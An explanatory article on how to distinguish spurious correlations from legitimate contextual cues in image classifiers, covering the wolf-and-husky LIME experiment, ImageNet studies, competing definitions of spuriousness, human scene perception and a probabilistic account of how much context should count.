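# Spurious correlations and contextual background concepts in image classifiers, and how to tell them apart in explanations

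## The wolf and husky experiment, and the terms needed to discuss it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "computer mouse". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs rather than from rules written by a programmer. This training does not require the network to base its label on the target object, which is the thing the label names. The background is everything else in the photograph, including other objects and people's hands, and it often carries information about the label too. A classifier that depends on the background may have a defect, or it may be using context as people ordinarily do. When the dependence is a defect, researchers speak of a spurious correlation, which is an association between something in the image and the label that the classifier should not rely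 on, though they disagree about why it should not.

In a much-cited experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs (huskies). They picked the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

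The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with an explanation added to each. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

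The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method the same paper introduced. LIME cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest weights make up the explanation, and for the husky mistaken for a wolf, they showed snow.

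The result is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame implies. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and they report no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Almost half the students had suspected snow from the two errors alone. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a later experiment with 200 users that separated people who knew spurious signals might be present from people who did not. Most importantly, Ribeiro and colleagues built the fault into the model deliberately, so the husky experiment does not show how often classifiers go wrong in this way by accident. Retellings tend to omit this. For example, *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022)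 describes the husky model as a reasonably accurate neural network that relied on snow, without mentioning that the fault was deliberate.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, raised a different doubt, about whether LIME really hides the patches it covers. They ran LIME on the husky photograph with another network, Inception v3, which gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. In their version, greying out a patch means filling it with its own average colour, so a patch of snow becomes off-white and still looks like snow. With every patch but one covered, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77% when the filling was the average colour, but only 9% when it was black. This is a fair objection to the method, but it does little to weaken the case that the wolf classifier used snow. A patch that LIME cannot really hide should, if anything, come out as less important than it is, and the evidence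 that the classifier used snow comes from the choice of training photographs and its answers on the 60 further images.

The same fault also arises without anyone planning it. Researchers train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes in its most common version. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) includes photographs of a bird feeder with no bird that four different ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Because the four classifiers share such errors, the paper attributes them mainly to the make-up of the training photographs.

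### Fingers and desks

Other cases resemble the snow at first sight. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, give the example of fingers, which often appear in photographs of the class "Band-Aid" but are not part of a plaster. A classifier can depend heavily on such surroundings. Crowd workers judged one visual feature in Band-Aid photographs to lie outside the object. When Singla and Feizi added mild noise to that feature's regions in 65 of the photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell by 41.5 percentage points. It fell by 43.1 points for another such feature.

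*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reproduces a photograph from the class "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a desk, a keyboard and a monitor. These surroundings help identify the mouse, because a small rounded object is more likely to be a mouse beside a keyboard than on a beach. People reason this way all the time. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of an office desk with a monitor and a mouse, where the item in front of the monitor is probably a keyboard. Few people would call that inference a mistake, especially when half of the object is hidden.

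However, a classifier can rely too heavily on context. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs and compared the classifier's scores. Their mouse classifier did well by the usual measure, with an average precision of 0.88 out of 1. But in more than 90% of cases, erasing one of the other objects gave a lower "mouse" score than erasing the mouse.

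A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "snow", "fingers" or "desk", and that corresponds to a pattern inside the model. These three are non-target concepts because they are not part of the target object. Calling them non-target does not settle whether relying on them is a defect. A contextual concept is a non-target concept that carries information about the object because the two tend to occur together in the world, as desks and computer mice do. This raises the question of whether a classifier that uses a desk to recognise a mouse has the same fault as one that uses snow to recognise a wolf, a milder form of it, or none.

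The strength of a model's dependence on context does not show whether that dependence is spurious. Shetty and colleagues also studied segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Erasing a plant changed the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, which they considered reasonable and harmless, since a pot without a plant looks rather like a rubbish bin. Erasing a car changed the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. They called this weaker dependence spurious, and potentially catastrophic in a self-driving car. Distinguishing the two cases required a judgement about the world and about how the model would be used.

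Newer networks still rely on the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing an object's natural surroundings lowered classifiers' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Images showing only the surroundings still led to the right label 13.3% of the time on average across six models. These figures measure dependence on the background as a whole and cannot separate its useful part from its harmful part.

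### From pixels to a score

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The numbers in the later layers are called features. Researchers also use "feature" for a visible property of the image, such as a beak or a patch of water, and much of the work on explanations rests on the hope that the two can be matched. In the ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi examined, the last layer before the output has 2,048 features.

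The final step is a weighted sum. For a class *c*, the network computes

*z_c* = *w_c1* · *r_1* + *w_c2* · *r_2* + … + *b_c*

where *r_1*, *r_2* and so on are the strengths of the features in this particular image, the weights *w* and the constant *b_c* come from training, and the result *z_c* is the logit, the raw score of the class. The network turns the logits into probabilities, and usually the class with the highest logit becomes its answer. Each product of a weight and a feature strength is the amount by which that feature raises or lowers the score.

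The background can affect a class's logit because nothing in the formula's sum marks a feature as belonging to the target object. If a feature that responds to monitors has a large positive weight for the class "keyboard", then monitors raise the keyboard logit whether or not a keyboard is present. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this case: the keyboard score drops when the monitors are removed but stays quite high when the keyboard is removed. For one photograph shown by Shetty and colleagues, their classifier gave a keyboard score of 4.67 after they had erased the keyboard, and 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed.

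### Why a good test score can hide the dependence

Developers normally train a network on some of their labelled photographs, the training set, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. This can reveal that a network has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a misleading pattern found throughout the collection, because both sets usually come from the same source. If every wolf in the collection stands in snow and no husky does, a network that detects only snow will get a perfect test score.

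*LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that explains the method in plain language, attributes the problem to the way people gather data, which can introduce correlations that do not exist in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the problem in text rather than images. They trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in a standard collection of newsgroup posts. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on the test set but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. A second version, trained after they removed many such words, scored lower on the test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that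 did worse on the web pages.

Image classes with identical accuracy can differ just as sharply in how much a network relies on regions outside the object. Singla and Feizi compared the classes "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". A network had 100% accuracy on the unaltered images they used from both classes. When they added heavy noise outside the object, accuracy fell to about 40% for the arch and almost to zero for the ostrich.

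### What a heatmap shows and what a concept adds

Accuracy alone does not reveal these cues, so researchers turn to explanations of individual predictions. The most common form is the attribution map, a heatmap of how much each region of the image contributed to the prediction. The patches that LIME highlights are one version. Other methods produce a similar map by tracing the prediction score backwards through the network's layers.

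An attribution map shows which part of an image a model relies on. This was nearly enough to explain the wolf classifier, because the highlighted area contained little except snow. Highlighted areas often contain more than one thing. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap for a feature covers both a cougar and the wires of a fence or cage, so a reader could conclude that the feature detects the animal. When Singla and Feizi altered the image step by step to strengthen the feature, a procedure they call a feature attack, the wires became more prominent, which showed that the feature had to do with wires. Other cues aren't confined to one part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches one by one will not explain this label, because the tone is everywhere.

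A concept-level explanation also shows what the classifier used, by listing named or visualised concepts with a measure of each one's importance. "Wires" and "cougar" are then separate entries even where they overlap in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) argues for concept-level explanations on the grounds that an ordinary attribution map adds together the contributions of many internal features, so readers can't see the role of each one.

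Even a list of concepts leaves out how the objects in an image relate to each other. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a person and a stethoscope. These same two concepts suggest a doctor when the person is wearing the stethoscope and a patient when it only touches them during an examination.

Concept-level explanations also leave out facts needed to judge the concepts they list, a limit that matters more for snow and desks. An explanation of the wolf classifier would list "snow", and one of a mouse classifier might list "desk", perhaps with the same importance. Neither would show whether wolves and snow, or mice and desks, still go together where people will use the classifier.

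## What makes a correlation spurious

A correlation can be called spurious for several reasons, as a medical example shows. Researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals and found that it was using a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. The token appears in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital, so the network could use it to estimate how common pneumonia was at that hospital. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) lists four possible objections to using the token: it is irrelevant to the task, the network may fail at other hospitals, a doctor would not diagnose pneumonia this way, and wrong diagnoses could harm patients.

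### How researchers use the term

To find out which objections are common, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and of adequate quality, and added 16 frequently cited works. Each read these 65 papers separately and noted the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious. They then compared notes and settled on four categories. With an assistant, they applied the categories to the remaining 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

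The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers (44%), was that it does not generalise to new data. Other reasons were that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it is harmful (80 papers, 28%), and that a person would not use it (53 papers, 18%). A paper could fall into several categories. Only 12 papers (4%) used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

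These shares are rough, because sorting the papers took judgement. For example, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe some features as irrelevant to the label, and Bell and Wang quote them as an example of the relevance objection. But Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that many features researchers call spurious are needed for the right answer, such as the word "not" when a program judges whether two sentences contradict each other.

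A single paper can also use several definitions. In the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call background, texture and secondary objects "non-essential", and say these features are spurious because their link with the label tends to change when the data change. On the same page they give the statistical definition, correlation without causation. The three descriptions often pick out the same features, but they differ on whether contextual features are spurious.

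### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third factor that influences both, rather than from one affecting the other. A common test is to intervene, which means changing one and seeing whether the other changes.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an example from restaurant reviews. Suppose that half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and that reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. In a simplified version of Eisenstein's model, the share of pizza reviews that are positive is

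P(positive | pizza) = (1 + *α*) / 2

where *α*, a number between −1 and 1, is the strength of the preference. If *α* is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" helps to predict the verdict. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. The word carries information about the label without affecting it. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, *α* would be negative, and a program that had learned to trust the word "pizza" would do badly.

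Some recent machine-learning papers still describe spurious features in causal terms. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) calls them predictive on average but not causally related to the label, and gives image textures and background artefacts as examples.

This definition counts some stable and useful correlations as spurious, which is a drawback. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious. Yet predicting the tides from the brightness of the night might work reasonably well. Desks and computer mice are correlated in a similar way, since office work brings both into the same room.

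Causes are also hard to identify in photographs. Neither snow nor grey fur makes an animal a wolf. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) points out that many of the features caused by an object's presence in a scene are its own parts, such as a car's wheels. Surroundings can be causes or effects. In an example from *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), a road causes a car to be there, and the car causes its shadow. A classifier allowed to use only causes of the car's presence could use the road but not the wheels. If effects were allowed too, it could also use the shadow.

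A defender of the causal definition can answer that the label is what matters, and that people usually choose it after looking at the picture. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which one of two fictional students argues along these lines. The test is then whether a careful annotator would choose a different label if the feature changed. The annotator would still choose "wolf" if grass replaced the snow, but not if a husky replaced the wolf.

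This makes the causal definition usable for most photographs, with two limits. The first, which the other student in the dialogue mentions, is that some labels don't come from the image, such as an X-ray label based on a biopsy. The second is that the test's result for context depends on the image. An annotator can ignore the desk when a mouse is in plain view, but may need it when only a corner of the mouse is showing. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and they note that it varies from one example to the next.

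### Not part of the object

Singla and Feizi define core features as the visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. This main definition does not involve causation. To apply it, they asked five crowd workers whether a feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and counted the feature as spurious if most of the workers placed it outside the main object.

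They chose this wording after an earlier version, which told workers that a feature is spurious if removing it would not change the label, had failed. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can still recognise a dog without them. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on concept vectors (directions in a model's internal representation that each stand for one concept), seems to have the same problem. It defines a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if the feature predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it, and few parts of an object are strictly necessary.

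Singla and Feizi's definition is easy to apply because most people will agree that fingers are not part of a plaster, even if they know nothing about where the photographs came from. But the definition makes all context spurious, including both the desk beside a computer mouse and the snow under a wolf.

What counts as the object also depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a catch, from the class "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. The object is harder to define when the label names a scene. Singla and Feizi's dataset marks a spurious feature for the class "lakeside", but it is difficult to say which parts of an image do not belong to a lakeside.

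Singla and Feizi also describe a formal version. For a label *L*, core features *C* and a spurious feature *S*, it amounts to

P(*L* | *C*, *S*) = P(*L* | *C*)

This means that someone who already knows the core features learns nothing more about the label from the spurious one. If *C* includes only the core features visible in the photograph, the formal version no longer matches the verbal one. The visible part of a half-hidden mouse may not be enough to determine the label, and the desk then adds information. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that even the formal version is incomplete, because it leaves out other factors that may influence these variables.

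However, the study did not rely on location alone. Its noise was mild enough to preserve the content of the image, so the large drop in accuracy on "Band-Aid" is evidence that the model depended on the surroundings more than the task required. Object membership can therefore be used to list candidate spurious features, and evidence about the model can be used to determine which of them matter.

### Failure in other environments

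Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They begin with photographs of cows, most of which show green pastures. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in pastures, and 90% in another. The difference is a sign that the link between cows and green backgrounds is unstable. Researchers usually shuffle their photographs before dividing them into training and test sets, which hides such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues instead separate the photographs by environment, meaning the setting they come from, such as a country or a hospital.

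Their formal definition starts from a representation *Φ*, which turns an image *X* into features. The representation is invariant if one and the same classifier, working from those features, is the best possible in every environment. For the usual ways of measuring error, this means that the average label *Y* among images with the same features *h*,

E[*Y* | *Φ*(*X*) = *h*]

is the same in every environment where those features occur. With a label that is either 0 or 1, the average is simply the probability of a 1. The same features must therefore give the same odds wherever the image comes from.

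Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they reversed a random quarter of the labels, so shape alone could give the right answer only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network trained with their method, invariant risk minimisation, which penalises features whose link to the label differs between environments, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. The colour was part of the digit itself, so separating the object from its surroundings would not have exposed the problem.

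This definition leaves room for useful context, because a desk is acceptable if it predicts a mouse equally well wherever people will use the classifier. But the result depends on which environments are chosen, and a misleading cue that is equally strong in all of them looks stable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, notes that invariant risk minimisation relies on the assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training environments. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), environments can differ a great deal and still leave some spurious features almost unchanged. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which invariant risk minimisation prefers an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments.

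Including every conceivable environment does not help either. Bell and Wang observe that every correlation fails in some environment, so all correlations would then be spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore include only environments that result from what they call valid interventions. Roughly, these may change anything except how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes. This restriction is principled, but it brings back the causal definition and its difficulties. Bell and Wang object that researchers almost never know the causal structure they would need.

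Eisenstein links the two definitions more practically. A change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a complex system, and some parts change more easily than others. For example, reviewers' taste in food varies from place to place far more than the meaning of "delicious" does. Correlations without a causal basis are therefore more likely to fail in a new setting, though some will hold. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. For image classifiers, that would include knowing where people intend to use them.

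Even researchers who agree on the environments can disagree about what has to stay the same across them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reverses Arjovsky and colleagues' condition. It defines a core feature as one that is equally common among images with a given label in the training and test data, and a spurious feature as one whose frequency among those images changes. Suppose that 80% of wolves and 20% of huskies stand in snow, both in the training photographs and where people use the classifier. Snow is then a core feature under this definition. If half the animals in the training photographs are wolves, 80% of the snowy training photographs show a wolf. If only a tenth of the animals are wolves where people use the classifier, that figure drops to 31% there, so snow fails Arjovsky and colleagues' condition.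 Any other feature that does not fully determine the label, including the shape of the muzzle, would fail it for the same reason.

### Not what a person would use

Some researchers hold that a model should use only the correlations that a person would use for the same task, a view Bell and Wang call human-likeness. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises animals by the texture of their fur and ignores their shape. Critics object to this classifier because people rely mainly on shape. Singla and Feizi's definition would not count the correlation with fur texture as spurious, because fur is part of the animal.

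The human-likeness definition lets us count the desk beside the mouse as a legitimate cue without data from other environments, but it depends on people seeing in one known way. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that some central findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Developers may also want a system to do better than people. If a network found a real sign of disease that radiologists had overlooked, it would be strange to call the sign spurious because they had missed it. The definition is easier to defend as a warning that a classifier's errors will be hard to foresee if it uses cues that would never occur to the people who have to judge when to trust it.

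### Correlated, spurious and harmful

*Spurious Features Everywhere* distinguishes between correlated, spurious and harmful features, terms that other papers often conflate. Let *C_k* be the set of images that contain an object of class *k*, such as a hummingbird, and let *S* be the set of images that contain a certain feature, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if it frequently appears in images with the object (*C_k* ∩ *S*) but also appears in images without it (*S* \ *C_k*). It becomes spurious when a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class. It is harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict *k* when the object is absent.

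Whether a correlation is spurious thus depends on the classifier as well as the data. The term also covers acceptable context, since the paper notes that people also use context to become more confident. For example, a desk that slightly raises the "mouse" score counts as a harmless spurious feature.

The paper describes two types of harmful features. In a class extension, the classifier predicts *k* on all of *C_k* ∪ *S* instead of only on *C_k*. For example, classifiers label empty bird feeders "hummingbird" and eucalyptus plants "koala". This may not lower test accuracy, so the error may go unnoticed until people use the classifier. A shared feature appears in two classes but is more frequent in the training images of one. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". The same feature can cause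 both errors, since the classifiers also label bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird".

The test for harm does not require a theory of causation, and the errors it finds are hard to defend on any view. However, ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes do not include bird feeders or eucalyptus. A classifier that must choose from these classes cannot label an empty feeder correctly, and "hummingbird" may be one of the more reasonable choices. The bees and fountains are stronger evidence because the correct labels were available.

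The test also misses errors caused by a missing background feature. A network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because there is no grass, even if grass alone would never make it predict "cow".

Joshi and colleagues also use the idea of sufficiency, but they apply it to the true label. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question. They admit that this definition may make every feature spurious, because context can almost always alter a feature's effect. The two ideas work better together, with a harmful feature defined as one that is sufficient for the classifier's answer but not for the true label. For example, a feeder can lead the classifier to answer "hummingbird" when the image contains no hummingbird.

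Bell and Wang's survey uses "harmful" in a different sense, to refer to social and ethical damage. Even a stable correlation can do such damage. For example, online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups really are correlated with abuse. But a filter that uses the correlation will also remove innocent posts that mention them.

### Six cases compared

The definitions give the following verdicts when applied to the same cues.

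| Cue and label | Not causal | Not part of the object | Fails in other environments | Not used by people | Harmful (sufficient without the object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, "wolf" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious wherever huskies also live in snow | Spurious if the animal is visible | Harmful: huskies in snow became "wolves" |
| Fingers, "Band-Aid" | Spurious | Spurious | Depends: fails for plasters in a box or on a knee | Acceptable as a hint | Unknown: the noise test did not show fingers alone |
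| Desk, "mouse" | Disputed: office work explains both, but a desk is also where people put a mouse | Spurious | Acceptable in offices, doubtful in product photographs | Acceptable | Only if an empty desk becomes a "mouse" |
| Water, "ship" | Disputed: water brings ships as roads bring cars | Spurious | Acceptable at sea, fails in a dry dock | Acceptable | Only if an empty sea becomes a "ship" |
| Eucalyptus, "koala" | Disputed: the trees attract koalas | Spurious | Acceptable in koala habitat, fails in plantations abroad | Acceptable as a hint | Harmful: plants alone became "koalas" |
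| Metal token, pneumonia | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious when the mix of hospitals changes | Spurious | Only if the token leads to a diagnosis for healthy lungs |

Nearly all the definitions agree on snow and the metal token, which helps explain why researchers use such cases as examples and why the choice of definition can seem unimportant. But that choice determines whether the desk, the water and the eucalyptus count as spurious. All three are spurious under Singla and Feizi's definition and acceptable under human-likeness. Under the stability definition, the answer depends on where people use the classifier.

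Wild koalas are usually found near eucalyptus, and this correlation has a causal basis, so a person would sensibly treat the tree as evidence for the answer "koala". But most eucalyptus trees have no koala in them, and the classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere* went wrong by treating the tree as sufficient evidence.

A classifier can therefore misuse a sound correlation. It is reasonable for a desk or a eucalyptus tree to have some influence, but the classifier is wrong to give the cue so much weight that it can replace the object. With the metal token, even a small influence on the diagnosis is a defect, because the token has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

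## What context is, and when relying on it improves recognition

A classifier should rely on a desk only as much as the desk helps identify the object lying on it. How much it helps depends on how strongly desks and the object are associated in the places the photographs come from, and on how much of the object is visible.

Computer vision researchers do not agree on a definition of context. *Context in object detection* collects several definitions, one of which includes the time of day, the season and the temperature. The review distinguishes three levels of context. Prior knowledge is what someone knows before looking at the image, for example that a photograph comes from a city street and is unlikely to show a lion. Local context comes from the area around the object, and global context comes from the whole scene. The review counts an object's own parts, such as a monitor's stand, as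 local context, but they belong to the target object and so are not contextual concepts.

### Five relations between an object and its scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations distinguish a normal scene from a jumble of objects. They illustrated each with a fire hydrant that violates it:

- Support: most objects rest on a surface. The hydrant floats in the air.
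- Interposition: an opaque object hides what is behind it. The outline of a building runs through the hydrant.
- Probability: an object occurs in some scenes and not in others. The hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: an object that belongs in a scene has its usual places there. The hydrant stands on top of a mailbox in the street.
- Size: objects have familiar sizes relative to each other. The hydrant is larger than a building.

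Biederman and colleagues invited proposals for a sixth relation, but had found none acceptable in several years of discussion. They rejected the most common suggestion, turning the object upside down, because it changes the object's own features. In *The role of context in object recognition*, Oliva and Torralba (2007) do count an object's orientation relative to its surroundings as context, since chairs usually face the table and cars usually point along the street. In one of their pictures, viewers see a car and a pedestrian in a street, although the pedestrian is the same blurred shape as the car, rotated 90 degrees.

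These relations are stronger for some objects than for others. A plate is usually on a table but may be on a shelf, while a hydrant is always on the pavement. Oliva and Torralba also averaged hundreds of photographs centred on a keyboard. A monitor and a table were visible in the average, although nobody had chosen the photographs to include them. Averaging photographs centred on hydrants showed little more than the ground.

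### How context affects people

The psychologist Stephen Palmer tested the effect of context in 1975 by showing 64 students a drawing of a scene and then, briefly, a drawing of an object to name. According to a teaching sheet by ShortCutsTV (2017), the students named 83% of the objects correctly after a fitting scene, such as a kitchen before a loaf, and 63% when they had seen no scene. They got 49% right after a scene that did not fit, such as a kitchen before a drum. They did worst, at 40%, when the object did not belong in the scene but looked like something that did, such as a loaf-shaped mailbox after a kitchen.

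Davenport and Potter repeated the test in 2004 with colour photographs, and *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes the experiments in full. They pasted objects into 28 backgrounds and then swapped the objects in pairs, so that a zebra appeared in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each photograph for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, and typed the name of the object. They were right 82% of the time when the object fitted the background and 68% when it did not. The object also affected how well people recognised the background. Another twelve people named 70% of the backgrounds correctly when the object fitted and 54% when it did not.

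However, people did best, at 91%, when the object appeared on plain white. Fitting backgrounds helped only compared with unfitting ones. Davenport suggests that an isolated object benefits from a clear outline. This may also explain why Palmer's result differed. Palmer's students saw the scene before the object, so the scene could shape what they expected to see without obscuring the object's outline.

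Biederman and colleagues used a harder task, in which 96 students each read the name of an object, saw a drawn scene for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a dot where some object had been. The student had to say whether that object was the named one. When it was, students missed it 24.9% of the time in a normal scene and 45.0% when the object violated one or more of the relations. A hydrant on a mailbox was as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so people used more than their knowledge of which objects usually occur together. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, likewise found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper positions relative to each other. A classifier that responded only to the presence of a desk would use less of the context than people do.

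Critics have asked whether context changes what people see or only what they guess. Henderson (1992), in *Object Identification in Context*, argued that viewers who know an object's name in advance can use the scene to guess whether it was there. Hollingworth and Henderson later tested this by offering viewers two names that suited the scene equally well, or equally badly, and the advantage of fitting scenes disappeared. Davenport replies that these tests favoured unfitting objects, since whenever one appeared, it was the object tested. In the 2004 experiment with objects, viewers had no names to choose from, and they named an object that belonged to the background in only one of 168 trials with an unfitting object. This makes simple guessing an unlikely explanation, although the experiment was small.

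The dispute matters less for classifiers. Henderson cites a study by Masson suggesting that a scene changes how much evidence people require to decide that an object is present. Requiring less evidence for a more likely object is sensible, whether this happens during perception or afterwards.

Context can also mislead people, so their use of it is not a perfect model for a classifier. In an experiment by Brewer and Treyens that ShortCutsTV also describes, people waited in an office and later listed what they had seen there. Almost a third remembered books, although there were none. The office setting led them to remember books, much as an empty bird feeder leads a classifier to predict "hummingbird". People also learn new associations quickly, whether or not those associations will last. Oliva and Torralba report an experiment by Chun and Jiang in which people learned within 30 minutes to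 predict one unfamiliar object from another.

### How much a desk should count

Probability theory specifies how much influence a desk should have. Suppose that a classifier must decide whether a small rounded object is a computer mouse or a bar of soap, and that a desk is visible. The odds of "mouse" against "soap" are the product of three ratios:

P(mouse | shape, desk) / P(soap | shape, desk) = [P(mouse) / P(soap)] × [P(shape | mouse) / P(shape | soap)] × [P(desk | mouse) / P(desk | soap)]

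The first ratio compares how common the two objects are, the second how well the visible shape fits each, and the third how often each appears with a desk. If 80% of mice and 2% of soap bars appear with a desk, the third ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so a visible desk multiplies the odds of a mouse over a soap bar by 40. A missing desk multiplies those odds by 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2.

With mice and soap equally common, the probability of "mouse" comes out as follows.

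| What the shape suggests | Desk visible, in offices | No desk visible, in offices | Correct value where desks are equally common with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither object | 98% | 17% | 50% |
| Soap, 10 to 1 | 80% | 2% | 9% |
| Soap, 100 to 1 | 29% | 0.2% | 1% |

When the shape is ambiguous, the classification depends on the desk. When the shape favours soap by 100 to 1, the desk lowers the classifier's confidence, but soap is still the more likely answer, with a probability of 71%.

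If an online shop photographs all its goods on the same desk, the desk carries no information about which object is shown, so the correct factor is 1. A classifier trained on office photographs still multiplies by 40, which was correct for the offices. If the shape favours soap by 10 to 1, the classifier answers "mouse" with 80% confidence, when the correct probability is 9%.

The same calculation applies to a network's logits. Under the usual conversion into probabilities, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 40 adds about 3.7 to the difference. A feature that responds to desks therefore has the right influence in offices if it raises the "mouse" logit by about 3.7 relative to the "soap" logit.

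The formula assumes that shape and desk are independent once the object is known. Among mice, for example, those on desks must look the same as those elsewhere. The assumption fails badly when several cues have the same origin. Desks, monitors and keyboards all indicate an office, so the second and third add little to the first. If each cue alone multiplied the odds of a mouse by 40, a classifier that treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 64,000. An object whose shape favored soap by 100 to 1 would then be classified as a mouse, at odds of 640 to 1. A network learns its weights together, so it can partly correct for this overlap, but only to the extent that the overlap appears in its training photographs.

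### Why snow can outweigh any shape

In the training photographs of the husky experiment, 100% of the wolves and 0% of the huskies stood in snow, so the ratio of the two proportions is unbounded. A classifier that used this ratio directly would label any animal in snow a wolf, even if the animal's shape favoured a husky by a million to one. Training a weighted sum of cues has a similar effect, because increasing the weight on a cue that separates the classes perfectly always improves the fit to the training photographs. Only a deliberate penalty or the end of training limits the weight's growth.

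Such a small collection can't justify this certainty. Suppose ten of the 20 animals were wolves and ten were huskies. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary photograph with snow and one without to each class. The proportions become 11/12 and 1/12, and the factor drops from infinity to 11. If the animal's shape favoured a husky by 100 to 1, the probability that it was a husky would then be about 90%.

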